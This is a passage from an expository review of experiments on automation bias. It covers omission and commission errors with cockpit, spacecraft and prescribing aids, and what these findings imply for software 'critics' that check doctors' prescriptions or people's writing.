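A correlation of 0.44 means that students' agreement with these statements is associated with about 19% of the variation in their misses. With 39 students, the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 0.14 and 0.66, so the association is probably real but its size is uncertain. The direction of cause is also unclear. Students who had handed the gauges over to the aid may have missed events as a result. Students who realised that they had missed events may have explained this afterwards by telling themselves that the gauges were the aid's job.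 Some may simply have been reporting that they had stopped looking, which doesn't explain why they stopped. The belief that the aid improved accuracy had the same correlation with omission errors, so we can't tell from the data whether students felt excused or thought that the aid was good.

Relying on an aid in this way may still be sensible if it frees attention for something else, but there was little sign of that in this experiment. The aided students did not track the circle significantly better than the unaided ones, and they found the task just as difficult and reported just as much effort.

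### Making people accountable

To test whether a sense of responsibility affects omission errors, Mosier and Skitka's group tried changing it in parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that in both experiments, participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it significantly more often and made significantly fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise reports less bias among people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance.

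In the 1998 pilot study, the experimenters' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. A difference appeared only when Mosier and colleagues later compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check their instruments more. Pilots who had caught the failures might also have reported more responsibility afterwards than those who had missed them. Mosier concluded in 2009 that accountability is one factor that encourages more analytical work with the instruments, but a comparison made after the fact cannot establish that.

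Professional pilots are already responsible for the safety of their aircraft, so an experimenter's reminder may have added little to their sense of responsibility. The same would apply if a hospital reminded doctors that they remain responsible for errors the software misses, since doctors already know they are legally responsible for the prescriptions they sign.

### Crews, training and a reminder to verify

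Skitka's next experiment tested remedies an airline could adopt. She recruited 144 students; 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In a pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events and worked through two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The simulated aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives, this time over four flights.

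The experiment varied training as well as crew size:

- Some students learned that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map.
- Others learned that they must check every directive.
- A third group also had to check, and heard in addition that people over-rely on automated aids, that this leads to omission and commission errors, and how to prevent both, including by watching the instruments when the aid gave no prompt.

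For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared alongside every directive.

On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and 51% missed at least one. Neither the second person, nor the training, nor the on-screen prompt made a significant difference to these omissions. Commission errors were more common, at 3.25 out of six. Training reduced them, but being told to verify was not enough by itself, and neither was the prompt. Students with the ordinary training averaged 3.84 commission errors, those told that they must verify averaged 3.31, and those taught about the two kinds of error averaged 2.59, about a third fewer than with the ordinary training.

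Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later reported the same contrast in an article on this experiment, writing that training about automation bias "successfully reduced commission, but not omission, errors". The remedies themselves may be part of the reason. The word "Verify" appeared only with a directive, so it did not appear during the six events that mattered for omission. The instruction to verify directives did not apply to those events either. Only the training about bias told students to watch the instruments when no prompt came, and they had to remember this without a reminder. A wrong directive, by contrast, gives a trained person an occasion to recall the training.

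The experiment rules out a large effect of training on omission errors with some confidence, but it hardly rules out a small one. Individual students varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.81 around the average of 1.85 errors. With groups of this size, a reduction as large as the one in commission errors would probably have shown up, but a reduction of half an error would more often than not have been missed. The experiment also had no unaided group. Unaided students in the previous experiment missed very few such events, so most of the 1.85 errors are probably due to the aid, but this comparison relies on a baseline from a different experiment.

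Adding a second student helped far less than independent watching would have. A solo student missed about 31% of the unannounced events. If two students had watched independently, and the same events hadn't been hard for both, they would both have missed an event only about 10% of the time. The crew's average would then have fallen from 1.85 missed events to about 0.6, which should have been a visible change. Perhaps each student left the watching to the other. Skitka describes this tendency, citing earlier research in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes as people working alone. Or perhaps the multiplication problems kept the co-pilot's eyes off the gauges. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. According to Skitka, a companion study with professional pilots at NASA Ames also found errors in two-person crews,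 but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

This result is discouraging for hospitals, since a pharmacist who reviews a doctor's order is in much the same position as the co-pilot. The result applies most clearly where the reviewer can see that the software has raised no alert.

### Failing to look, or seeing and discounting

Skitka designed three paper scenarios to find out whether people make commission errors because they never look at the contrary evidence or because they see it and discount it. Two of the scenarios are also relevant to silence.

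In the first study, 70 students imagined themselves as pilots of an aircraft with two engines. The computer indicated a fire in one engine, and the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of this scenario, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges. Their average score was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). They went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people who have both sources in front of them don't discount the gauges, and that commission errors in the simulator therefore came from not looking at the gauges.

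The other two scenarios concerned an overheating car engine, with 69 students, and an overheating nuclear reactor, with 61. Half of the students read a version in which the computer raised the alarm and the gauges were normal. The other half read a version in which the gauges showed trouble and the computer reported that all was well, even after a request to check again. This second version is the closest any of these experiments comes to a critic that displays "no problems found".

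In the reactor scenario, students whose gauges showed trouble while the computer gave the all-clear followed the gauges on about 69% of their choices. Students for whom only the computer raised the alarm followed the computer about 68% of the time. They favoured whichever source reported a problem, and more strongly when wrongly doing nothing could release radioactivity. The car scenario gave the same pattern when it was safe to stop. In a dangerous neighbourhood, where stopping was also risky, students no longer preferred to act.

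An all-clear from a machine does not usually persuade people to ignore a fault they can see. If that holds in real work, omission errors come mainly from people searching less, and a doctor who has noticed a dangerous interaction will usually act on it whatever the software displays. But the students in these scenarios had no competing work, read the contrary evidence in plain words, and risked nothing by choosing an imaginary shutdown. It is less clear that a doctor who only half-suspects a problem would act on it. Even in the reactor scenario, nearly a third of the choices left the reactor running despite the gauges, although the computer was the more reliable source in a quarter of all the variations.

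Mosier describes a later study, from 2007, in which pilots who met contradictory information took longer to make a diagnosis, looked at more information and double-checked more often. Under time pressure, pilots searched significantly less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. This suggests that a conflict between the instruments and the machine makes people more careful if they have looked at enough of the instruments to notice it.

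### An aid that announces events is not a critic

The monitoring aid in these simulators differed from a critic, which limits what the results can prove. It announced simulated events and recommended responses before the student had responded, and no student produced a plan for it to examine. In the terms used here, it was a machine-first aid, and a student who relied on it to monitor the gauges might have formed no view at all of an event it missed.

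The aid's silence also differed from a critic's. The aid was silent for most of each flight, usually because nothing needed doing, and its silence was never a response to what the student had done. The experiments therefore can't show whether people stop thinking once a critic has raised no objection to their work.

The experiments are also uninformative about borderline evidence. A gauge was either in the red zone or not, and students knew that the gauges were always right, so there was little room for the aid's silence to make them require stronger evidence before responding. The students also had no findings of their own to withdraw. The experimenters chose which events the aid would miss, and unaided students caught 97% of them, which suggests that these events were easy to notice. People rereading their own prescriptions would be unlikely to catch 97% of the errors that a real critic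 misses, so the critic's silence could lower their detection rate by less.

The results on remedies seem more likely to carry over to critics, because they concern what people do when the aid is silent. Students who knew the aid was fallible still missed events it didn't report, and a reminder attached to its messages could not help when it sent none. A hospital that adds "please verify" to its drug alerts should expect the same limitation.

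Making the doctor choose the drug first should help prevent omission errors if the students in Skitka's study made them because they weren't looking. It should not help if the students had handed over responsibility to the machine, because a doctor can do that before choosing. Skitka's correlations fit both explanations.

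## Experiments on attention, alarms and exposure to failures

Skitka counted the events that students missed while their aid was silent, but we can't tell from her counts whether the students had stopped looking at the gauges or were looking without taking anything in. Other researchers came closer to an answer by varying how many other tasks people had, logging which readings they opened, and varying how often the machine missed faults or raised false alarms. Their aids, like Skitka's, were machine-first.

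### Watching alone and watching while busy

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some people the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

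After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its misses than people whose routine varied in reliability. When people only had to monitor the systems, they caught the misses very efficiently in both conditions. So they were able to see the malfunctions, and the lapses occurred when steering and fuel tasks competed for their attention.

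The effect of steadiness is hard to explain if relying on an aid is simply reasonable learning. Some people in the steady condition had a routine that missed many malfunctions, so they had good reason to keep watching it. Unless the whole effect came from people whose routine was steadily good, something about constancy itself reduced attention. Critics are usually steady in this sense, since their rules stay the same from week to week.

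A good critic fails far less often than the routine in that experiment. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail only once. One group steered, managed fuel and monitored the engines; a second only monitored the engines; and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. People doing all three flight tasks were worse at noticing the single automation failure than engine malfunctions under manual control, the unaided baseline.

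In both the group with three flight tasks and the group with the simple vigilance task, more people noticed a failure in the first ten minutes of the half-hour than in the last ten. The people who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late. Since attention also faded on the simple task, Molloy and Parasuraman's three-task group may have declined for ordinary reasons unrelated to automation. The comparison with manual control is better evidence that the automation caused some of the misses.

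Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found a similar loss among experienced air traffic controllers in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*. They gave the controllers an aid that predicted conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. The controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload when the aid was reliable, but they detected one particular conflict better with no aid than with an imperfect one.

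### Attention as the common cause

Parasuraman and Manzey, whose 2010 review tied complacency to competing tasks, explain such results by attention. They argue that complacency and most automation bias result from the same process, in which a person withdraws attention from the raw information about an automated task and turns it to other things. How much attention the person withdraws depends on the person, the situation and the machine. This can happen without the person deciding to hand over responsibility or thinking especially highly of the aid.

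Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how the withdrawal could develop over time. Each time the aid is right, the person trusts it slightly more and checks it slightly less. Checking less saves effort and usually has no bad consequences, so the habit reinforces itself. A failure has the opposite effect, and Manzey and colleagues expected one failure to matter much more than one success.

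If this is right, a silent critic is especially likely to make people careless. Because the doctor doesn't notice most of its misses, they seem like successes and strengthen the habit of not checking, when they should weaken it.

### Opening the readings and still missing the fault

The attentional account predicts that people who make errors will have looked at less information. Manzey and colleagues tested this with a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system in which the readings are hidden. The operator clicks on a tank, a flow meter or a graph to see its reading for ten seconds, and the computer logs every click. An aid announces each fault with a diagnosis, which the operator can check by opening two to four readings. For the most complex faults, the check also includes a test of the controls.

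In these experiments the aid gave wrong diagnoses rather than staying silent, so the errors were errors of commission. In the first, 42 engineering students worked with one of three versions of the aid, and another 14 worked without one. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 aided students accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 unaided students identified the fault correctly. Because both groups had to diagnose the same fault, the design allows a comparison with unaided people, which Skitka had thought impossible for commission errors.

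According to the logs, only seven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had skipped any of the necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading once the readings conflicted with the diagnosis, while students who missed it kept to their normal pace.

The second experiment, with 88 students, tested whether such people had taken in what they looked at. The simulation stopped as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the experimenters asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Of the eleven students who accepted the diagnosis, six had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as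 it would have been if the aid had been right, when it had been much lower. The fifth student remembered the contrary readings correctly but followed the aid anyway, and could give no clear reason.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. The direct evidence comes from four people, who may have noticed the readings but misremembered them. Someone who has just accepted a diagnosis may reconstruct a reading to match it, much as Mosier's pilots recalled indications of a fire that had never appeared. But only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings. The timing data from the first experiment also suggest that the students missed the conflict when they looked, rather than forgetting it afterwards.

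A critic's silence may have a similar effect, because it also gives people a reason to expect that everything is normal. After the software raises no alert, a doctor might open the medication list, read it at the usual speed, and not register the blood thinner. The hospital's records would still show that the doctor had checked. The effect is probably weaker than it was for these students, who could infer from the aid's diagnosis which value to expect. Having the doctor choose the drug first doesn't prevent this error, because the doctor still expects the order to be correct when checking the list afterward.

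### How false alarms affect reliance on silence

According to Meyer's analysis, misses should lower only reliance, and false alarms should lower only compliance. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with extreme cases. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to work out whether the gauge's value had left a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds. The gauge went out of range on half of the 80 trials.

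Some students had no aid, and others had an aid that spoke only when it detected a failure. The experimenters told the students with an imperfect aid which kind of mistake it would make. They measured tracking error only in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alert, so a high error suggests that students were attending to the gauge while the aid was silent. The last column gives d′, a measure of how well students told failures from normal trials.

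| Aid | Failures announced | False alarms on normal trials | Tracking error before any alert | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 131 | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 98 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 243 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 182 | 2.61 |

The text of Dixon and colleagues' report gives the tracking error with the perfect aid as 131 rather than 98, but it also says that this aid seemed to improve tracking, which only makes sense if the lower error belongs to it. The improvement fell just short of statistical significance. If it is real, relying on a good aid's silence freed some attention for the other task, an effect that Skitka's experiment did not find.

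Students whose aid was prone to misses overlooked only 5% of the unannounced failures, compared with about 41% for Skitka's aided students. Omission errors can therefore become rare when people know that an aid's silence is weak evidence that nothing has failed. In this condition, the risk of a failure was 44% after silence, barely below the 50% before it. But the students' vigilance made them track the target less well than students with a perfect aid and report failures on 18% of normal trials, compared with 7% for the perfect-aid group.

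The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students who understood this could have ignored the gauge until the aid gave an alarm. Yet tracking among students with this aid suffered at least as much as among those whose aid missed most failures, and it was clearly worse than with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, whereas misses reduce only reliance.

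Nearly half of the alerts were false (32 of 72), and judging one meant reading an awkward gauge and doing some arithmetic. The students may have watched the gauge during the silence so that they could judge the next alert faster. If so, the tracking error partly reflects this preparation and doesn't measure only distrust in silence.

Dixon and colleagues describe earlier experiments with simulated drones that had similar results. Pilots guided a drone, searched for targets and monitored four gauges with the help of an audible alert. In one experiment, more misses affected only measures of reliance, while more false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance, but the experiment was too small to establish this firmly. A follow-up with eye tracking found that frequent false alarms drew people's gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

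Wiczorek and colleagues, whose students relied on a green cue only if the red cues were usually right, considered why the effects are so lopsided. The proposal that people notice false alarms more easily than misses can't fully explain this, because the students saw a cue on every trial and were told after each one whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may still pay more attention to cases with an alert, or may fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm. They also cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while compliance fell only after the warnings lost more accuracy.

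Designers of critics therefore face a trade-off. A critic with many false alarms wastes its users' time but may also keep them checking for errors themselves, while one whose few warnings are nearly always right may lead users to trust its silence more than they should. For example, if the hospital software that checks drug pairs but not doses gives excellent warnings about drug pairs, doctors might conclude that an order without a warning is probably fine in every respect, including the dose.

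### Letting people experience a miss

The simplest way to make people careful about an aid's silence is to let them see the aid miss faults. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tried this in the spacecraft simulation with 23 engineering students (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 2008). The experimenters warned all of them that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check the system. Half of the students trained with an aid that detected all ten faults. The other half trained with an aid that missed two of the ten, and the experimenter told them after each training unit how many faults they had detected.

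In the test that followed, the aid detected nine faults, missed the tenth, detected two more, and then missed the thirteenth. The omission rates were:

| Group | Omitted at first miss | Omitted at second miss |
|---|---|---|
| Warned only | 80% | 22.2% |
| Warned and exposed to misses in training | 18.2% | 18.2% |

With groups this small, the percentages in the first column must mean 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. The students who had experienced misses also opened more readings while no alarm was showing, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

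A warning alone did little. Before the aid's first miss in the test, the students who were only warned had seen it detect all 19 earlier faults. After that miss, their omission rate fell almost to that of the trained students, so one real failure seems to have had roughly the same effect as the training. Reasonable learning could explain much of this, because each group behaved as its experience suggested. The trained students had seen the aid detect 80% of faults, and the others had seen it detect 100%. A hospital that trained its doctors on a 20% miss rate would have to consider whether they would check too much if the software missed only 5%.

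One result somewhat weakens the attentional account. Students who caught the machine's first miss had not opened significantly more readings during the earlier faults than students who overlooked it. But the experiment was small and could easily have failed to detect a real difference, or some students may have opened the readings without taking them in.

Experiencing misses didn't change how the students treated the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings needed to check a diagnosis, and 74% of all the students accepted a wrong one at the end of the session. Conversely, in an earlier study by the same laboratory, students who experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't look around more while the aid was silent.

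This specificity fits the results of Skitka's training, which reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. It also means that hospital staff who learn about the software from its false alerts will probably not become more careful when it raises no alert. They need to see examples of dangerous orders that it failed to flag.

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues gives some idea of how long the benefit of exposure lasts, though again for wrong diagnoses. Some students met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Of these, 4.5% accepted another at the end, compared with 20.4% of students for whom it was the first. In the groups that worked for two hours, students who had met the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings and the others 92%. The stated trust of students who had met the early failure fell sharply and then slowly recovered, but their checking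 did not decline. A survey asking doctors how much they trust their software could therefore poorly reflect how carefully they check. Two hours in a laboratory can't show whether the effect would survive months of uneventful work.

### Inserted faults and turns without the machine

If the effect of exposure to failures fades, an organisation can repeat the exposure during normal work. Airport security does this with threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of fictional weapons or explosives to X-ray images of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted them. The added pictures make targets less rare and give screeners prompt feedback, which they almost never get when they miss a real threat.

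Inserting errors is harder with a critic, because the person being tested wrote the work. A doctor would recognise a drug that she hadn't chosen, and an inserted error might reach a patient. The software could instead hold back some of its correct warnings for a minute and display them if the doctor didn't find the fault. In the hospital example, with 80 correct warnings in every 1,000 plans, holding back ten would raise the share of faulty plans among those that drew no warning from 2.3% to 3.4%, and the doctor would soon learn about each of the ten. Bahner and colleagues did something similar in training, where they made the aid stay silent about two faults and then gave feedback. But doctors who learned about the delay might wait for the warnings and rely on the critic as much as before.

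Another remedy is to have people do the automated task themselves from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, studied shifting a task between the person and the machine during the work. Shifts based on a model and shifts based on the person's performance both improved people's monitoring of the automation.

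The equivalent for a critic would be to turn it off for some plans and tell the doctor so. Suppose the hospital did this for one plan in ten, and doctors caught the same share of faults with or without the critic. A doctor who catches 60% of faults would then let through about three more bad plans per 1,000, and one who catches 95% would let through fewer than one more. The practice would be worthwhile only if it made doctors noticeably better at checking the other 900.

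This remedy may matter less for critics than for other aids, because people who use critics already do the task by hand every time. A doctor who has just read the record and chosen a drug is in a better position than an operator who has spent half an hour watching automation work. The experiments support the human-first order to that extent.

### An explicit message that nothing was found

If the critic displays a message when it finds no fault, the doctor can at least tell that the program ran. This removes the extra risk of the critic being down without anyone knowing, but only if the doctor notices when the message is missing.

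People may read "no problems found" as approval of the whole order. Wiczorek and colleagues' green cue was an explicit all-clear, and students did not rely on it when the red cues were too often wrong. Dixon and colleagues' aid stayed silent instead of giving an all-clear, and false alarms weakened reliance there too. False alarms thus seem to have much the same effect whether the machine gives an all-clear or stays silent. Neither experiment tested the same aid with and without an all-clear message, so they don't show how much the message itself adds to reliance.

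Most students in Skitka's reactor scenario did not dismiss trouble they could see when they got an all-clear, so the main danger of such a message is probably that people stop looking. The wording of the message might reduce that danger. Bahner and colleagues found that their students could distrust one function of an aid without distrusting another, which suggests that people can keep track of what a machine does well and badly. A message such as "drug pairs checked, doses not checked" would use that ability and give the doctor something specific to look at. It would not help when the software missed a drug pair it should have recognised, and a doctor who saw the same line 50 times a day might stop reading it.

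## Experiments with critics that check a person's own work

The aids in Skitka's cockpit experiments and Manzey's spacecraft experiments monitored a machine, whereas a critic checks work that a person has already done. Researchers have tested programs that check prescriptions, letters, essays and blood-test analyses, but in several of these experiments the person had done much less of the work than the word "critic" implies.

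### A prescribing system whose alerts sometimes failed

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (David Lyell and colleagues, 2017) reports the experiment closest to the hospital example. In it, 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees at Australian universities used a simulated prescribing system.

Each student prescribed for nine invented patients. For each patient, the screen showed a short history and a list of medicines to enter into the system. Exactly one medicine on every list was dangerous for that patient, for example because it interacted with another drug or came in a harmful dose. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. From within the system, students could look up any medicine in the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard reference.

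The software behaved differently from patient to patient:

- For three patients it checked nothing. The experimenters told the students so and advised them to use the reference.
- For three it displayed an alert once the student had entered the dangerous medicine.
- For three it gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and displayed a false alert for a safe one.

A student who got an alert could either remove the medicine or give a reason and prescribe it anyway. The table shows the share of scenarios in which students missed the dangerous medicine.

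| Scenario | No software | Correct alert | Alert missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three medicines | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Three medicines, with an interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Eight medicines | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| All | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |

The unaided students missed nearly half of the dangers, so most of the misses in the last column are not omission errors in the strict sense. The miss rate was 28.7 percentage points higher than the unaided rate, and this excess makes up about 37% of the misses. In Skitka's simulator the share was more than nine-tenths, because her unaided students missed almost nothing. But the medical students' catch rate fell by a larger proportion. They caught 51% of the dangerous medicines on their own and 22% when the alert failed to appear, a drop of more than half, compared with about two-fifths for Skitka's students.

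The software still did far more good than harm when it worked. If it caught 80% of dangerous medicines and students behaved as they did in this study, they would miss about 22% of the dangers instead of 49%. They would be worse off with the software only if it missed more than about 59% of the dangers. These students are more like the doctor who catches 60% of faults alone, and has little to lose by relying on a critic, than the doctor who catches 95%. More than half of them rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair, and seven had any training in electronic prescribing. Experienced prescribers would probably catch more dangers on their own, so they could lose more by relying on the software.

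The estimate also assumes that students would react to rare failures as they did to frequent ones. The software failed in half of the scenarios in which it was running. Lyell and colleagues expect that users of more accurate software would be even less able to notice its failures, which would make the remaining misses more harmful than the 78% figure suggests.

### What the students had been told, and what they looked at

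The experimenters told the students that testing had shown the alerts to be "highly accurate" but occasionally wrong, so they should always double-check with the reference and follow it if the two disagreed. A similar warning had also done little for the students in Bahner's spacecraft simulation. In the prescribing experiment, an instructional video may have weakened the warning by showing the alerts working correctly. The students also got no feedback until the end, so until then they could learn that the software had missed something only by noticing it themselves.

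The result is harder to interpret because a missing alert always came with a false one. The software displayed exactly one alert per patient, either correct or false. A student who had just removed the medicine named in a false alert might well have thought that this patient's problem was solved. Students dropped the safe medicine in 64.3% of the scenarios with a false alert, compared with 7.4% of those without software.

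The experiment measured the combined effect of a missing alert and a false alert, so software that only stayed silent might have led to more omission errors or fewer. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms made people rely less on silence, which suggests more omission errors without the false alert. But a false alert also draws attention to the wrong medicine, which suggests fewer.

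A detail of the interruption task supports distraction as the explanation. In three of the nine scenarios, the experimenters interrupted students who were viewing drug information and asked them to calculate a dose, which required finding and remembering three pieces of information. That part of the analysis excluded students who never triggered the interruption, of whom there were 36 when there was no software, 22 when the alert was correct and only four when the software was wrong. It seems that nearly all the students opened the drug reference when the software gave a false alert, but only 70% did so when they had no software.

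Yet 92 of the 116 students who opened the reference after a false alert missed the dangerous medicine. The alert linked directly to the entry on the medicine it named, so many of them probably read about that safe medicine and then moved on. The experimenters had told them to open the reference. If this reading is right, most of these students did check, but only the medicine the software had flagged.

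Missing alerts affected some kinds of danger more than others. Allowing for the number of scenarios, students overlooked nearly twice as many drug interactions and wrong drugs when the alert was missing as they did without software. For wrong doses, the increase was only about a fifth. Perhaps students expected the software to check for interactions but saw the dose as their own responsibility. Nobody had told them what kinds of error the system checked for, so they had to guess. Alternatively, most of them may have missed the wrong doses even without software, which would have left little room for missing alerts to make things worse.

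### No effect of longer lists or interruptions

Students did not rely on the software more when the case was complicated or when something interrupted them, although Lyell and colleagues had expected them to. When the alert was missing, they overlooked 79.2% of the dangers on short lists, 79.3% with an interruption and 75.0% on long lists.

These null results are weak evidence of no effect. The long lists had eight medicines and 17 pieces of information, and the short ones had three medicines and six pieces, but unaided students did about as badly on both, so the longer lists apparently did not make the task much harder. After an interruption, students returned to a screen that still showed their half-finished orders, which made it easy to resume. The interrupted group also excluded anyone who hadn't opened the reference, and those students were presumably among the less careful. The experimenters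 had planned for enough students to detect differences of about 25 points, so a five- or ten-point effect of interruption would usually have gone unnoticed.

The large omission effect is more informative because the task had no competing work. In the flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, the lapses came when other tasks competed for people's attention. The medical students had nothing else to do, yet their catches fell by more than half. One difference is the effort that checking takes. A glance at a gauge shows whether something is wrong, while finding a dangerous prescription means comparing each medicine with the patient's conditions, test results and other drugs, or reading a reference entry. When a check takes that much effort, people may skip it even without another task to do.

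### Who acted first in the prescribing experiment

The software alerted students only after they had entered a medicine, so it had the timing of a critic. But the experimenters chose the medicines, and the students' job was to enter the list and leave out anything dangerous. Lyell and colleagues modelled the task on a common part of junior doctors' work, which is entering a patient's existing and new medicines when the patient arrives in hospital.

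Acting first can only protect people who have had to think the case through, and a student who copies "warfarin" from a list need not have thought about the drug. The experiment therefore shows that people miss dangers when the critic fails and they have typed an order that somebody else devised, but not how often they would miss dangers in their own plans. They might miss fewer because they would know the case better, or more because they would have a stake in the plan.

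The experiment does give some evidence that people don't work more carelessly when they expect a critic to check them. Besides missing the planted dangers, students made other mistakes, mostly in transcription, such as entering the wrong dose or leaving out a medicine. The software never alerted them to these. Students made 137 such mistakes without software, 86 with correct alerts and 91 when the software was wrong. If they had typed carelessly because they trusted the software to catch their mistakes, they would have made more with it than without it.

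This is only modest evidence against carelessness in the first attempt. Transcription is a small part of prescribing, and some of the unaided students may have left medicines out on purpose because they doubted them. An alert may also have made students look at their entries again.

### Defaults and drop-down lists in a real hospital

*A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* (Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox, 2020) reports interviews with 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists at one large English hospital, where the prescribing system checks dose ranges, interactions and contraindications. Participants said they expected the system to prevent errors, and that this made them complacent. They also said they dismissed alerts without really thinking about them because there were so many. A person can do both, since someone who dismisses a stream of mostly needless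 alerts can still assume that a prescription is safe when no alert appears. The study relies on volunteers' accounts of their own habits and gives no rate of missed errors.

The software is meant to check a prescription after the doctor writes it, but the interviews showed that it also supplies part of the prescription. It suggests drug names after the doctor types the first few letters, and it fills in a default dose and frequency. Eighteen of the 23 participants described people picking the wrong item from a drop-down list. One junior doctor contrasted this with handwriting, where "you know what you're writing". A senior doctor described a patient who took 10 mg of the muscle relaxant baclofen once a day as a tablet. When the team switched him to a liquid because he had trouble swallowing, the system filled in 5 mg three times a day, its default for the liquid.

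An inappropriate default dose can easily pass the software's checks because it is a normal dose for most patients. So can a drug clicked by mistake that happens to be safe for the patient. For a default dose, silence means only that the software did not flag a value it had proposed itself. The doctor formally acts before the check, but the software has already filled in the dose, and the doctor may never have considered it. Prescribers told Alshahrani and colleagues that they sometimes left an inappropriate default in place because this meant less conflict with the system.

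### Unmarked errors in letters and code

A spelling or grammar checker underlines suspected errors and leaves the rest of the text unmarked. In 2005 Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the Katz Business School, and his colleagues tested how this affects the way people handle errors that the checker misses.

The experimenters asked 65 students to edit a business letter in Microsoft Word, with the checker on for 37 of them and off for 28. The letter contained five errors that the checker underlined, five that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out", and five correct passages that it underlined by mistake. They used the students' university entrance test scores to split them at the median into groups with higher and lower verbal ability.

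- On the errors that the checker marked correctly, both groups did better with it on, and the weaker group improved until it did as well as the stronger.
- On the correct passages that the checker marked, both groups did much worse with it on, because they changed text that had been right.
- On the unmarked errors, the stronger students did best with the checker off. With it on, they left about twice as many errors in the letter and did no better than the weaker students.

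The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that, with the checker on, the stronger students made 16 errors on average and the weaker ones 17. Those averages can't refer to the 15 planted items alone, but they fit the finding that the checker removed the stronger students' advantage.

The result on unmarked errors matches the earlier arithmetic, in which the most careful users can lose the most by searching less. An average over all users can therefore mislead. A company that tested the checker only on weak writers would see a clear benefit and no sign that it made its best editors worse. The size of the loss is uncertain because there were only about 16 students in each combination of ability and software.

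Galletta told the newspaper, "It's not a software problem, it's a behavior problem." The design of the letter casts some doubt on this. The checker marked five of the ten real errors, and half of its ten marks were wrong. It was therefore a mistake either to follow the marks or to trust the unmarked text, but the students could not know how unreliable the checker was on this letter unless they already knew the answers. They had presumably formed their habits on ordinary documents, where most of the underlined words were probably simple typing errors.

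If skilled users lose the most, a designer might want a critic to behave differently for different people. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools According to User and Task Characteristics*, question the common assumption that each alerting tool has one ideal threshold, and propose tailoring it to the user's ability and the difficulty of the task. For example, a grammar checker might mark more doubtful passages for a good editor, who may be better at dismissing false marks. Galletta's results cast doubt on that advantage, since false marks misled the stronger students as easily as the weaker ones.

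The students in this experiment were checking a letter somebody else had written, not their own work, and those who had the checker on could see its marks as they read. They were in much the same position as a programmer who reviews a colleague's code after an automated reviewer has commented on it. Galletta's results suggest that such a reviewer is at risk of overlooking faults that have no comment beside them, particularly a reviewer who would have found many of them alone. They are weaker evidence about the colleague who wrote the code, who receives the comments as criticism of finished work, knows the code and may remember where it was hard to write. Replacing the human reviewer with a language model may not remove the problem. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models a code scanner's notes. False assurances that a safety check was present lowered the models' detection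 of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, whereas false alarms never significantly lowered their accuracy.

### Writing one's own text, and errors the checker does not cover

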